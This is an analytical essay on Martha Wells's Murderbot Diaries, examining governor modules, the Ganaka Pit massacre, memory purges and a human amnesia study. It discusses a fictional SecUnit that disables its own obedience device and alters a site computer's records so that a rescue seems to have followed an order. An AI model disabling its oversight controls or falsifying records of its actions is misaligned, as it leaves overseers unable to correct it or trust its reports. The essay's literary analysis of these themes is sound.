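# Memory Purges of Security Units in Martha Wells's Murderbot Diaries

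## What is a SecUnit, and who controls it?

*The Murderbot Diaries* is a science fiction series by the American writer Martha Wells. Its narrator is a SecUnit (short for Security Unit), a manufactured guard that is part machine and part cloned human tissue. Companies own SecUnits and rent them to clients. The narrator has secretly disabled the device that enforced its obedience, and uses its freedom mostly to watch serials. It privately calls itself Murderbot, and the books use the pronoun "it" for the character.

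### The series and its narrator

Tor has published eight Murderbot books. The first four are novellas that tell one continuous story: *All Systems Red* (2017), *Artificial Condition* (2018), *Rogue Protocol* (2018) and *Exit Strategy* (2018). The novel *Network Effect* followed in 2020. *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021) is set before that novel, and *System Collapse* (2023) and *Platform Decay* (2026) continue after it. The short stories include "Compulsory" (2018), set before the first book, and "Home" (2021), set just after the fourth. *All Systems Red* won the Hugo and Nebula awards for best novella, the series as a whole won a Hugo in 2021, and a television adaptation began in 2025.

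Murderbot narrates nearly all of the series in the first person. *Home* is an exception and follows Dr. Ayda Mensah, the scientist whose survey team rents Murderbot in the first book and who then buys it from the company. The critic Alex Brown notes in Reactor's *Martha Wells Book Club* (2025) that the first book is technically a letter from Murderbot to Mensah, and that the first-person form lets Wells keep her narrator unreliable.

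Will Slocombe, a literary scholar, and Louise Dennis, a computer scientist, locate Murderbot's unreliability in its reports about its own thinking. Their paper *Enforcing Machine Ethics* (2021) takes an example from "Compulsory", in which a mine worker is about to die in a shaft. HubSystem, the computer that runs the site, orders Murderbot to stay where it is because a safety bot is coming, but that bot is 200 metres above and will arrive too late. Murderbot drops down the shaft and saves the worker, then alters HubSystem so that the rescue seems to have followed an order. It explains that it sometimes does things and is not entirely sure why. Slocombe and Dennis find only one motive that the story supports, which is that Murderbot chose to save the worker and did not recognise the choice as its own. Readers can therefore usually trust Murderbot's account of what it did, but should be more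 careful with its account of why. Its account of what it did is also unreliable for events that the company deleted from its memory.

### Humans, bots and constructs

The people and machines of the series fall into four groups: humans, augmented humans, bots and constructs. Augmented humans have implanted technology, such as an interface to the feed, the data network that carries everything from shipping schedules to soap operas. Bots are machine intelligences with no organic parts. They range from simple cargo haulers to the research ship that Murderbot names ART, which is powerful enough to frighten Murderbot. Constructs combine machine parts with cloned human tissue, including brain tissue. SecUnits are constructs, and so are ComfortUnits, which provide sexual and other personal service and have no built-in weapons.

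A SecUnit has a human face, an energy weapon in each forearm and a data port at the back of its neck. It does not eat, needs little air and can regrow damaged tissue. On duty it wears armour and usually keeps the helmet opaque, so few people have seen its face. In *Artificial Condition*, when Murderbot wears ordinary work clothes, the crowd on a space station takes it for an augmented human.

Slocombe and Dennis argue that constructs and augmented humans differ less than Murderbot admits. They read a construct as an enslaved cyborg, made partly from cloned human material and given a human head and face, and they wonder whether the "bot" in Murderbot's name is a psychological defence against facing its own condition. This is conjecture, but Murderbot gives it some support. Late in the first book, it rejects the idea that a construct has an obedient bot half and a human half that wants to escape,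 and says it was "one whole confused entity" that did not know what it wanted.

Only constructs carry governor modules, the devices that punish disobedience. Slocombe and Dennis attribute this to constructs being part human and part machine. Programming is enough to control a bot, but a construct's human tissue brings impulses that nobody programmed. They find no bot that breaks its programming in the books they discuss, which run up to 2020.

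In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot explains that the first constructs were supposed to be no more intelligent than the duller sort of bot. Guards that dull need expensive human supervisors, so the makers raised the constructs' intelligence, which caused anxiety and depression as side effects. Mensah calls the result a "hellish compromise". The constructs' intelligence also lets them disagree with their owners, and the governor module keeps them obedient.

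### Company property

The company that owned Murderbot is a bond company, which sells clients a guarantee of their safety and pays if it has to rescue them. A SecUnit comes with the guarantee. Mensah did not want to rent one and explained why at the deployment centre, in front of Murderbot. Her reluctance seems to have been common, since Publishers Weekly's review of *All Systems Red* describes Murderbot as a "semiorganic corporate profit center" whose clients mostly do not want it.

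The company stored its SecUnits between contracts. Murderbot spent that time in a repair cubicle, in a transport box or on standby, and learned the name of the station where it was kept only after it had left, from a news broadcast. The company shipped it to each contract as cargo, usually to an isolated installation or an uninhabited planet, and it never saw the parts of a station meant for passengers. In the field, its place was in a side compartment with the supplies. In the opening scene of *All Systems Red*, Murderbot climbs out of a crater carrying a badly wounded scientist and has to wait for Mensah's spoken permission before it may take her into the crew cabin.

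Murderbot says in *Artificial Condition* that its makers designed it to be, in effect, a component of a SecSystem, an installation's security system. A SecUnit on a contract constantly exchanges data with that system.

Constructs are legally property in the Corporation Rim, the region of space that corporations rule. Mensah's purchase took Murderbot off the company's inventory, but by its own account it is still property when it travels through the Rim alone. Murderbot expects that if its clients found out it was a rogue, a construct no longer under its module's control, its organic parts would be destroyed and the rest of it used for spare parts.

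Humans in the Rim can also end up in bondage. In *Home*, Dr. Bharadwaj, the scientist Murderbot pulled from the crater, is drafting a documentary about constructs. In her draft, she describes the Rim as a "slave state" that calls its slavery contract labour. She thinks constructs have it worse because their slavery is mental as well as physical.

Preservation, where Mensah and her team come from, lies outside the Rim. Its people descend from colonists whom a corporation left to die. It treats bots as citizens, though each must have an appointed human guardian. Murderbot remarks that the law sometimes groups constructs with bots and sometimes with deadly weapons. In *Home*, Mensah reflects that SecUnits are neither bots nor humans, so Preservation's protections for those groups don't cover them. The novelist K. Eason, in an essay for Reactor, takes guardianship to cover constructs too, and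 calls their status "separate and not quite equal". She observes that nobody there would hurt Murderbot, but humans would still supervise it.

The doubts in Preservation concern the purpose Murderbot was made for, not whether it is a person. In *Home*, a councillor who argues with Mensah accepts that it is a person and qualifies as a refugee, but asks whether she can separate the person from that purpose. She answers that she could not, and that Murderbot had done so itself.

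### The governor module

The governor module sits in the SecUnit's head. A SecUnit receives orders from its clients, from HubSystem and from the module itself. In *All Systems Red*, Murderbot's module still sends bursts of commands years after Murderbot disabled it, and Murderbot sets them aside without decoding them.

Besides specific orders, a SecUnit must follow standing rules, which Slocombe and Dennis collect from remarks across the books. It must stay within a hundred metres of at least one client and speak respectfully to clients, even when they are about to get themselves killed. It may not hack other systems unless a human directs it to. According to *Artificial Condition*, a SecUnit would also be punished for sulking.

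The breach must then be detected. Sometimes HubSystem logs the offence and triggers the punishment. The module can also process context itself, to a limited extent. In *Network Effect*, Murderbot explains that dead clients do not count towards the hundred-metre rule, since a SecUnit could otherwise kill one and carry the body around, and says that even a governor module would detect that trick.

The punishment is pain. Eason's essay for Reactor quotes Murderbot comparing it to "being shot by a high-grade energy weapon, only from the inside out". The module can also kill. Bharadwaj writes in *Home* that the only choice a construct ever gets is to obey or to suffer pain and death.

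These rules are not a moral code. If Murderbot's module had been working in "Compulsory", it would have punished Murderbot for saving a life. GrayCris, the corporation that is the villain of the early books, uses constructs to commit murder. Slocombe and Dennis describe the module as a way for one party to impose its rules on another, whatever those rules are.

Their main contribution is to ask which of three stages of an action such a device controls. An artificial mind *conceives* of an action when the action is one possible solution to a problem, *desires* it when it is the preferred solution, and *performs* it when it carries the action out. A governor could in principle work at any of these stages. A mind governed at the first stage would never think of killing its owner. One governed at the second could think of it but would not want to do it. One governed at the third could think of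 it and want to do it, but would be stopped from doing it.

Slocombe and Dennis settle the question with a scene from *Artificial Condition*. A ComfortUnit that belongs to Tlacey, the head of a mining company, suggests to Murderbot that they kill all the humans. ART has confirmed that the ComfortUnit's module is engaged. To Murderbot, the suggestion sounds like a line written by a human, probably Tlacey, but the feeling behind it seems real and not aimed at humans in general. Murderbot asks whether Tlacey knows that the ComfortUnit wants to kill her, and the ComfortUnit says she does. It then sends Murderbot malware, in which Murderbot later finds the message "Please help me."

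Even with a working module, the ComfortUnit wants to kill its owner, Tlacey, though the module prevents it from doing so. Tlacey knows what it wants and keeps it anyway, which shows how much owners rely on the module. Slocombe and Dennis find it odd that the module still lets the ComfortUnit ask a heavily armed stranger for help, which might well lead to Tlacey's death. The module restricts what a construct does directly, but not what it can bring about through someone else.

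It is harder to say whether the module blocks a forbidden act or only deters it with unbearable punishment. In one line that Slocombe and Dennis quote from *Exit Strategy*, the modules don't let SecUnits hack. In another, from the same book, Murderbot says that SecUnits could try, but their modules would punish them. The rules about distance and respectful speech fit the second description better, because a SecUnit can break them and is then punished. A remark in the first book about impulses from the organic parts that the governor is supposed to "squash" might suggest that it controls desire after all. The ComfortUnit's hatred of Tlacey counts against that reading, because a module that could remove wishes would surely remove the wish to kill its owner first.

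Slocombe and Dennis compare Wells's governor module with the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for real autonomous weapons, a separate component that vetoes a target if the laws of war forbid attacking it. Such a component can stay simple and easy to check while the system it watches grows complicated. But they note, from other work in machine ethics, that disabling that one component defeats the whole safeguard. Murderbot disabled its own module with codes it worked out from the specifications of all company systems, which the company had once sent it in a download.

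Owners also have cruder tools, such as the combat override module, which turns a SecUnit into what Murderbot calls a "gun puppet". An enemy tries to use one on Murderbot in the first book.

When Bharadwaj speaks of mental slavery, she contrasts constructs with contract labourers, who can at least think their own thoughts. The ComfortUnit plainly thinks its own thoughts too, but a construct that must hide every sign of what it thinks, even a sulk, has little use of that freedom. Its owner also has access to its mind through memory purges, which delete its stored memories but cannot reach its organic brain tissue. In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot mentions that the company did this to it "a few times", once after it had taken part in a massacre.

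## What happened at Ganaka Pit?

Fifty-seven people died in the massacre at Ganaka Pit, a small mining installation on RaviHyral. In *Artificial Condition*, Murderbot returns there roughly 35,000 hours (four years) later and learns that the deaths began with petty industrial sabotage. A rival mine sent malware to stop Ganaka Pit's cargo machinery and delay a shipment, and the malware spread to the SecUnits.

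RaviHyral is a moon of a gas giant in the Corporation Rim. According to the fan-edited Murderbot Wiki, several companies used to hold mining rights there. One of them, Umro, has since expanded its claim and runs most of the moon, and a few of the others have stayed on as contractors.

### How the malware spread

The two mines were competing to load a cargo transport. In the passage of the novella that Slocombe and Dennis quote, the malware was meant to "jump to the hauler bots and shut them down" long enough for the rival to get its shipment to the transport first. The plan did not require anyone to be hurt. TV Tropes' *The Murderbot Diaries*, a fan-written page, adds that the delay would also have lowered Ganaka Pit's performance statistics.

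The malware reached Ganaka Pit in an update to its four ComfortUnits. It was supposed to spread from them only to the hauler bots. It didn't affect the ComfortUnits themselves, but it used their feeds to get into SecSystem, which then infected the SecUnits, the bots and the drones. The SecUnits' constant exchange of data with SecSystem probably made this last step easy.

Murderbot says that, as a result, "everything capable of independent motion in the installation had lost its mind". The bots smashed at random into anything that moved. The SecUnits killed the humans they were there to protect and attacked each other.

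Slocombe and Dennis think the phrase about losing its mind implies that Murderbot had no working mind to decide anything with while it was killing. That makes "rogue" an awkward word for what happened. The publisher's summary of the novella calls Ganaka Pit the place where Murderbot "went rogue", which is right in the sense that its owner had lost control of it, but Murderbot had also lost control of itself. It gained that control only when it hacked its governor module.

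The death toll for the whole installation was 57, but this total does not show how many people Murderbot itself killed. Murderbot was one of perhaps ten SecUnits there, and the bots and drones were also out of control. The Murderbot Wiki's synopsis of the novella says that Murderbot killed 57 humans, although a few lines later it says that the malware made all the SecUnits go rogue.

### The ComfortUnits' rescue attempt

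The four ComfortUnits could still think clearly. They noticed that the SecUnits were fighting among themselves, while the bots hit anything that moved. They decided their best option was to reset SecSystem to its factory settings through its manual interface.

The plan was sensible because SecSystem had infected all the other machines, and a reset might have stopped them all at once. But someone had to reach the manual interface in person, through an installation full of SecUnits that were killing people. ComfortUnits have no built-in weapons, and *The Diary of the Artifically Inteligent Android* (Križková, 2024) adds that they are not skilled in combat. They stood no chance against the SecUnits, and all four died.

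Murderbot says that the ComfortUnits had no orders and no directive to act, and that they "voluntarily walked into the meat grinder" to save whoever was still alive. Because the ComfortUnits could make and carry out such a plan unprompted, Slocombe and Dennis infer that a governor module must forbid particular actions and leave a construct some freedom in everything else.

The contrast with "Compulsory" supports them. Murderbot disobeyed an order when it rescued the miner. The ComfortUnits had no order to disobey, so their modules presumably had nothing to punish, and they were free to risk their lives for humans who had not asked them to.

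### Getting back to the mine

Before the journey, Murderbot knew that it had killed clients on RaviHyral but not how it had happened. ART searched the records of mining accidents on the moon and identified the installation as Ganaka Pit.

Only people with an employment voucher or a pass from one of the mining companies may board a shuttle to RaviHyral, so Murderbot took a job. Three researchers, Rami, Tapan and Maro, wanted protection while they went to the moon to recover data that their former employer, Tlacey, had seized. Umro's security patrols are sparse and the moon allows private weapons, so visitors often bring guards. Murderbot, which ART had surgically altered to look more like an augmented human, passed as one under the name Eden.

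The researchers were in more danger than they realized. On the way in, a virus attacked their shuttle's navigation computer, and ART had to take control remotely and steer the shuttle to safety. After the group's first meeting with Tlacey, three attackers followed them, and Murderbot knocked the attackers unconscious. It then persuaded its clients to leave on another shuttle and believed they had all gone, but Tapan had stayed behind.

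Maps of the moon RaviHyral mark abandoned dig sites without naming them, so Murderbot and ART had to look for a tunnel that might lead to Ganaka Pit. Murderbot followed the tunnel so far below the surface that it lost contact with ART.

Wells describes the installation as dusty and long abandoned. In the SecUnits' ready room, Murderbot found ten empty cubicles, one of which must once have been its own. The sight gave it an "intense feeling" that it did not name. The empty cubicles are weak evidence of what became of the other SecUnits. Some may have gone on to new contracts, as Murderbot did, and others may have been destroyed in the fighting.

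### The evidence at the site

Murderbot connects to the control centre and finds security recordings from shortly before the massacre. In them, two human technicians discuss a strange piece of code that has turned up in their security system. Murderbot pieces together the rest from the site's records and concludes that "this had been a sabotage attempt, not a mass murder".

These were the installation's recordings, stored in the mine. Murderbot's own record of the same events had been in its head, and the company could purge that without affecting the mine's computers, so the recordings outlasted its memory. It is unclear why nobody wiped the control centre as well. Perhaps nobody expected a visitor to a mine without a name, or perhaps the people who closed it left in a hurry.

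The evidence is better for some parts of the story than for others. The technicians' conversation is direct evidence that foreign code was in the system before anyone died, but it took place too early to be evidence of the killing itself. Murderbot's account of the killing relies on what the ComfortUnits observed and decided, including why they chose the manual interface. A camera could have recorded them walking towards it, but hardly their reasons. Some of the account must therefore come from the ComfortUnits' own data, unless Murderbot inferred their reasons from their actions.

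Murderbot states the rival's intention as a fact, but it is a less direct inference, since it concerns what people at another company wanted. It does fit the evidence well. Malware written to make SecUnits kill people would hardly need to spread through ComfortUnits and hauler bots, and an attacker who wanted a massacre would not want the SecUnits to shoot at each other. Wells gives the reader no reason to doubt Murderbot's account of the intention, and the critics and summaries of the novella all accept it.

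Murderbot had also come to find out whether it had hacked its governor module before or after the killings. Slocombe and Dennis conclude from the discovery of the malware that the killings came first. This agrees with what Murderbot told Mensah's team in *All Systems Red*. It said that it lost control of its systems, that the company then retrieved it and installed a new governor module, and that it hacked the new module so that it would never lose control again.

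The malware shows that the massacre could have happened without a hack, but it doesn't rule out that Murderbot had already hacked its governor module. Murderbot's estimates of how long ago the hack and the massacre happened are too rough to show which came first. The simplest reading is still that the module was unhacked when Murderbot killed its clients. If so, the device that owners trust to keep constructs safe did not prevent the massacre.

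### What people on RaviHyral knew

ART found the massacre still in the public record, listed as an accident at Ganaka Pit with 57 fatalities and the cause given as "equipment failure". Murderbot thinks this label makes sense, because SecUnits often count as equipment. The four ComfortUnits are presumably missing from the total for the same reason.

The phrase "equipment failure" is literally true but misleading. It suggests a breakdown, and a reader of the entry would not learn that another company had caused the deaths or that four constructs had died trying to prevent them. The technicians had noticed the code before the killing started, and a record of their conversation was still in the control centre years later, so anyone who investigated on the spot could have found out more.

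The miners on RaviHyral knew that something terrible had happened, and according to TV Tropes, they still tell each other about the massacre as a horror story. ART found a formal record of it, although the same page says that all such records were deleted.

It is less clear who removed the name from the map. Murderbot suspects a cover-up. SuperSummary's study guide to *Artificial Condition* blames the corporations involved in general, on the grounds that they preferred to pretend the massacre never happened. That is plausible, since the rival mine, the operator of Ganaka Pit and the company that supplied Murderbot all had something to lose if the full story came out. But motive alone doesn't prove that any of them removed the name, and it is harder to single out one when all three had a motive. The omission may even be innocent, if RaviHyral's other abandoned sites are also unnamed on the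 map. The only deletion that can be attributed to anyone is the purge of Murderbot's memory, which the company carried out.

### Who acted, who was used and who was harmed

Several of those involved belong under more than one of these headings. The ComfortUnits belong under all three.

| Who | Part in the events | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The rival mining operation | Sent the malware to delay a shipment | None known |
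| The four ComfortUnits | Carried the malware without being affected by it, then chose to try to reset SecSystem | All four died |
| SecSystem | Passed the malware on to the other machines | Infected |
| Hauler bots, other bots and drones | The hauler bots were the intended target; once infected, the bots smashed into anything that moved | Infected |
| The SecUnits, including Murderbot | Killed humans and attacked each other while infected | Lost control of themselves; the company later purged Murderbot's memory |
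| The humans at the mine | Two technicians noticed the strange code | 57 died |
| The company | Retrieved Murderbot afterwards, purged it and gave it a new governor module | None known |

Of the parties in the table, only the rival intended to do damage, and it meant to delay a delivery. It is harder to say whether Murderbot bears any blame for its own part, and the facts of the sabotage alone do not settle that.

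### Freeing Tlacey's ComfortUnit

While Murderbot was underground, Tapan had been waiting on RaviHyral for a colleague of Tlacey's who had offered to return the data. That night Tlacey's ComfortUnit came to the door of Murderbot and Tapan's hotel room. It had orders to follow Murderbot and had worked out that Murderbot was a rogue SecUnit, but it had not told Tlacey this, or that Tapan was still on the moon. The visit ended with the ComfortUnit's hidden plea for help.

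The next day Tlacey took Tapan prisoner on her private shuttle. She sent the ComfortUnit to fetch Murderbot, which could come aboard only if it accepted a combat override module. Murderbot let the ComfortUnit insert the module. ART had disconnected the data port during the surgery, so the module did nothing and Murderbot still controlled itself when Tlacey let it aboard.

In the fight that followed, Murderbot threw the ComfortUnit across the room, overcame the guards and made Tlacey order the ComfortUnit to obey it. When Murderbot found that a guard had badly wounded Tapan, it killed Tlacey.

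Wells describes the ComfortUnit's fate in the last chapter. Back aboard ART, the ComfortUnit offered to help treat Tapan and Murderbot, but ART was already treating them. Murderbot then entered the ComfortUnit's systems and disabled its governor module. When they docked at the transit ring, the station near the moon, Murderbot told the ComfortUnit to leave and warned that it would track the ComfortUnit down if it hurt anyone there. ART said it had expected Murderbot to destroy the ComfortUnit.

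Murderbot denies that it acted out of kindness to this ComfortUnit and says it did so for the four ComfortUnits at Ganaka Pit. Slocombe and Dennis call this analogy illogical because the courage of four dead ComfortUnits is no evidence about a fifth, which had recently proposed killing all the humans. They add that the warning covered only the transit ring and that Murderbot had no way to enforce a wider one.

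Murderbot owed the four ComfortUnits something and could not repay them, so it gave another ComfortUnit the freedom they never had. The decision is hard to defend as a judgement about risk, but Murderbot does not present it as one. When it describes what it owed them, it includes itself among those they had died trying to save, although it was one of the SecUnits they had to get past.

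## How does a memory purge work, and what does it leave behind?

A SecUnit stores memories in both its living brain tissue and its data storage. A memory purge clears only the data storage, so the SecUnit keeps some memory of whatever its owner deletes. In a passage of *Artificial Condition* that Slocombe and Dennis quote, Murderbot says that purges of SecUnits are always partial. Murderbot remembered enough about Ganaka Pit to know that something terrible had happened there, but not enough to work out what.

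### Two kinds of memory

Data storage holds by far the better record. In *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot checks how much its face has changed since its time with Mensah's team. It searches its archived video, finds a good view of itself from Mensah's camera, and uses the timestamp to identify the moment. The archive therefore includes its clients' camera feeds as well as what Murderbot itself saw, and Murderbot can search the contents and put them in order.

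Storage can hold sensations too. Early in *Artificial Condition*, when ART tells Murderbot not to sulk, Murderbot replies with brief recordings of how the governor module's punishment feels. These are copies of the pain itself, which a human could only describe.

In *Network Effect*, Murderbot makes a digital copy of itself, which sends excerpts from its memory to another SecUnit to win that unit's help. According to TV Tropes, the copy's personality differs only slightly from the original's. If software alone can be so recognisably Murderbot, much of what makes it Murderbot must be in its data, and an owner who can delete that data has a lot of power over it.

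The organic side is harder to describe, because Wells says little about how the tissue and circuits work together. According to Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Murderbot's Cyborg Brain* (2025), the makers of the television series don't know how they do. In the books, fear shows up in the organic parts. Adrenaline floods them when ART first speaks, and every nerve in them twitches when Murderbot has to walk through a crowd. Murderbot also finds that practice at hacking unfamiliar systems has opened new neural pathways, so the tissue seems to learn.

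In a Scientific American interview, the neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga contrasts how computers and brains remember. A computer can play a whole film without an error, while a brain discards most of the detail, keeps a few points that seemed important, and reconstructs the rest around them. If Murderbot's tissue works like a human brain, it held only a sparse version of the massacre from the start, and the full record was in the data that the company deleted.

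A purge also seems to be selective. Murderbot says the company purged its "whole mass murder incident", which suggests that an owner can delete a single episode, and Murderbot could still work as a guard afterwards. Wells doesn't explain how the company chooses what to delete, or how much memory of the surrounding time is lost too.

The company may not be the only one able to purge a SecUnit's memory. When ART first shows its power, Murderbot realises that ART could break through its defences and strip its memory. Murderbot says it isn't normally afraid of things, and lists what it has been through, including gunshots, torture by clients and memory purges. But the inside of its head has been its own for more than 33,000 hours, nearly four years, and it wants to stay the way it is.

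### The ghosts in *Exit Strategy*

Murderbot gives its fullest account of what a purge leaves behind in an aside in the first chapter of *Exit Strategy*. Murderbot is on an automated cargo ship approaching HaveRatton Station, where it suspects someone is waiting for it, and it unpacks an evacuation suit so it can slip out through an airlock on the far side. It last wore the suit to escape from a shuttle after a combat bot attacked at Milu, an abandoned terraforming facility, and it wishes it could delete that memory.

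Murderbot can delete things from its data storage, "but not from the organic parts of my head". It knows this because the company has purged its memory, and afterward the images "hung around like ghosts in an endless historical family drama serial". Murderbot likes such serials but finds ghosts far more annoying in real life.

Murderbot treats its own deletions and the company's purges as the same sort of operation, with the same limit. It often complains that the company is cheap, but it doesn't blame cheapness for the traces of memory that purges leave behind. A more expensive purge would leave the same traces if it also worked only on data.

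The aside also suggests why Murderbot would be unwise to delete its record of Milu. The images in its brain tissue would probably stay, and it would lose the record that explains them. It can pause a recording, search it or skip to the end, but it can't control the images that its brain tissue brings back in the same way.

Murderbot identifies only one of the company's several purges, the one that followed the massacre. It doesn't say what the others removed or how it knows about them. It may have images that match nothing in storage, it may have noticed gaps in its timestamped records, or someone may have told it.

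Organic memories can be very clear. Later in *Exit Strategy*, Mensah asks why Murderbot likes *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*, its favourite serial. Wells writes that memory brought it all back as vividly as if it had just happened, and Murderbot blames "stupid human neural tissue". A single image can be sharp while the event it belongs to remains unclear, so this is consistent with the phrase "vague memories" of the massacre in the publisher's summary of *Artificial Condition*.

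### What survives and what is lost

The evidence of what survived the purge is clearest for images, which Murderbot itself mentions, and less direct for feelings. When Murderbot saw the empty cubicles at Ganaka Pit, it had an intense feeling that it couldn't connect to any remembered scene. The feeling could be left over from the massacre, or it could be a new reaction to the place where Murderbot already knew it had killed its clients.

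The same doubt applies to Murderbot's fear of losing control again, which it gives as its reason for hacking the new governor module. It could have that fear just from knowing what it had done, even if it remembered nothing.

Murderbot's remaining images have no timestamps, so they don't show the order of events. Murderbot tells ART that either a malfunction made it kill its clients and it hacked its module afterwards, or it hacked the module so that it could kill them.

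Murderbot doesn't remember the cause either. In *All Systems Red*, it told Mensah's team as fact that it had lost control of its systems. It is more careful with ART, saying that it thinks the module failed but needs to be sure.

ART thinks Murderbot should doubt more than that. In the exchange that Slocombe and Dennis quote, ART calls Murderbot's two possibilities illogical and first asks whether the incident happened at all. If it did, ART wants to know whether Murderbot caused it or someone else used Murderbot to cause it, and who benefited. This is a better approach. Both of Murderbot's possibilities assume that the explanation lies inside its own head, probably because the fragments it has to work with are there, but the malware that turned out to be responsible came from outside.

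ART also asks why, if a hacked module had caused the massacre, the company didn't check the module regularly afterwards and discover the present hack. This is some evidence against the hack having come before the massacre, but a careless company might have skipped the checks anyway. ART and Murderbot had to rely on such arguments until they could find records of the massacre.

The figure of 57 deaths comes from the public record. Murderbot could hardly have got it from its organic memory, since no single SecUnit would have witnessed every death. When Murderbot first describes the incident to ART, it says only that it killed "a large number of clients". It may even have learned partly from outside sources that it killed clients at all, since it also knows what the company did with it afterwards.

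### Rebuilding after a system failure

Later, the tissue that the company could not purge helps Murderbot recover. Near the end of *Exit Strategy*, Murderbot escapes with Mensah's team in a shuttle, and one of the company's gunships picks them up. A pursuing ship from Palisade, a rival security firm, attacks the gunship with a hostile program that uses stolen company codes to get past the gunship's defences.

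Murderbot merges its mind with the gunship's bot pilot to fight the program. They use recordings from Milu to lure the program into the empty shuttle, then jettison the shuttle. The gunship destroys it. The effort overloads Murderbot. Its systems fail and its mind breaks into fragments.

Murderbot wakes in the medical system of a Preservation ship and takes 37 hours to piece its memory together. The first intact section of storage it recovers contains the serial *Sanctuary Moon*. Rewatching it helps rebuild Murderbot's neural connections, and Murderbot uses the feelings it associates with the serial to locate the rest of its memory. TV Tropes credits its organic neurons, whose vague impressions allowed it to restart its memory.

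The serial was a good place to start because Murderbot had watched it so often and in so many moods. After ART frightened it in *Artificial Condition*, it put on an old episode and was calmer after three. When Mensah asked why it liked the serial, it told her that it felt like a person when it watched, but not that the serial also gave it context for its emotions. So by the time of the system failure, it had long connected particular feelings with particular stories, and those connections ran between its tissue and its data.

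The system failure differed from a purge because it left much of the data in place. The organic tissue worked like an index, which could help Murderbot find stored data but could not replace data that had been deleted. This is presumably why Murderbot could never reconstruct what happened at Ganaka Pit from the traces of memory it still had, and had to go to the mine for another record. In the television series, it instead recovers its memory from a copy of the deleted data, according to Theme Ontology's *The Perimeter story*.

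So the limit of the purge protects Murderbot as well as haunting it. The associations that help most are with a serial it discovered after it had hacked its module and could watch what it liked. Its remaining traces of the massacre don't seem to be what saves it. Murderbot formed the helpful associations for its own pleasure, using tissue the company had left in place.

Murderbot also finds a use for the memory it wanted to delete at the start of the book. It makes a short film of what it did on Milu and shares it with Mensah's team. It can do this because it still has the recordings, whereas it no longer has those from Ganaka Pit.

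### A comparison with human amnesia

Something like Murderbot's condition exists in humans, whose feelings can outlast their memory of what caused them. In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) compared five people who had severe damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain with five people who had no such damage. The hippocampus helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones. The patients could follow what was happening in front of them but soon forgot it.

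The patients watched 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and 20 minutes of happy ones on another. The sad clips included a funeral from *Steel Magnolias*, and the happy ones included practical jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos*, according to Scientific American's *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*. Five to ten minutes after the clips ended, the researchers tested what the patients remembered. The patients rated their feelings before the clips, right after them, after the memory test, and 20 to 30 minutes after watching.

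A healthy person remembers about 30 details from such clips, according to Medical Xpress' *Study* (2010). National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the comparison group recalled six to eight times as many details as the patients, so a typical patient probably recalled four or five. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips and could not recall a single detail afterwards, but she stayed sad for well over half an hour.

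All five patients still felt the emotion after they had forgotten most or all of what caused it. Sadness tended to last longer than happiness, and in two patients it did not fade during the experiment. Feinstein acknowledges that five people are too few for strong statistics, but points out that the effect appeared in all of them.

The experiment makes part of Wells's idea plausible. A brain can lose the facts of an event and keep the feeling, so deleting a record may not remove the distress. However, the clips tested only sadness and happiness, and fear is probably more relevant to a massacre. *Preserved re-experience of discrete emotions* (2018), a later study of amnesic patients, also covers fear and anger.

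In other ways the patients are a poor match for Murderbot. They lost the pictures and kept the mood, whereas Murderbot most clearly keeps pictures. Their feelings lasted for at least half an hour, while Murderbot's remnants of memory have lasted for years. The patients also had brain damage and could barely form new memories. As far as Wells tells us, Murderbot's brain tissue was healthy, and the company deleted a separate, machine-made record.

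A closer human equivalent might be someone with a healthy brain who loses every photograph and diary. But that person would normally remember a massacre quite well, and Wells leaves it unclear why Murderbot's brain tissue retained so little if the purge did not touch it. Perhaps a SecUnit relies on data storage for details, so its brain tissue never develops the ability to retain them. Or perhaps the malware disrupted Murderbot's mind so badly that the tissue recorded little in the first place, in which case the purge didn't cause all of the memory loss.

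The patients resemble Murderbot most closely in wanting an explanation. One told the researchers that she simply accepted happy feelings, but when she felt very sad she had to find out why. Feinstein suggests that the sadness lasted because the patients didn't know its source and so couldn't deal with it. He warns that erasing bad memories might prolong distress.

Merel Kindt, who has used a drug to dull people's learned fears, told National Geographic that the researchers could easily have tested this by giving the patients a reason for their sadness. They did not, so Feinstein's explanation remains a conjecture. If he is right, a purge is a bad way to spare a SecUnit pain, because it removes the facts that would help the SecUnit understand what it still feels.

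## What does the company gain by purging a SecUnit?

Murderbot says that a purge saves the company money. Lecture notes on *All Systems Red* from UNC Charlotte quote its reason: "We're too expensive to destroy." A purge could also help the company control its SecUnits, or hide what they have done and suffered, but readers have to infer those motives from the plot.

### Too expensive to destroy

After Murderbot killed its clients in the massacre, scrapping it would have meant paying for a replacement. The company instead purged Murderbot's memory, gave it a new governor module and rented it out again. Daily Kos' *The Language of the Night*, a commentary on the series, says the company "reconditioned" Murderbot, a term dealers also use for second-hand engines.

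The line about expense explains why the company kept Murderbot, but not why it deleted the memory. A SecUnit with a new module and an intact memory could also have gone back to work. The purge makes commercial sense only if keeping the memory would have harmed the company, perhaps by making Murderbot harder to control or by revealing facts the company wanted to hide.

*Blade Runner, Murderbot, and the Monstrous Machines of Corporate Capitalism* (Eason, 2023) calls SecUnits disposable. This seems to contradict Murderbot's remark, but both descriptions fit because the company freely uses up a SecUnit's body and still wants to keep the unit. Križková quotes Murderbot's explanation that SecUnits fight by throwing themselves at the target because 90 percent of their bodies can regrow or be replaced.

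However, Murderbot expects the company to break up a rogue SecUnit for parts, even one that has done nothing worse than watch serials. If that is right, the company would scrap a harmless SecUnit that it can't control but keep one that has killed its clients, as long as a new module makes it obedient again.

The UNC Charlotte notes also include the question of when a company takes a product off the market, and compare the novella with the case of the Ford Pinto. They quote the journalist Mark Dowie, who wrote that Ford's accountants had found that retooling the assembly lines and fitting each car with a safety device, such as a $5.08 bladder, would cost more than paying millions to survivors. The notes make this comparison at a passage about the company's liability if its clients die, but it also applies to the purge. A purge and a new module made one SecUnit fit to rent but did not fix the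 weakness that had let the malware reach it.

### The control argument

The argument that a purge is a means of control has four steps:

1. The governor module punishes what a SecUnit does and leaves it free to think.
2. A SecUnit's grievances, and any plans to escape, grow out of its experience.
3. A purge deletes the record of that experience.
4. An owner who can purge a SecUnit therefore has a hold on its thinking that the module does not provide.

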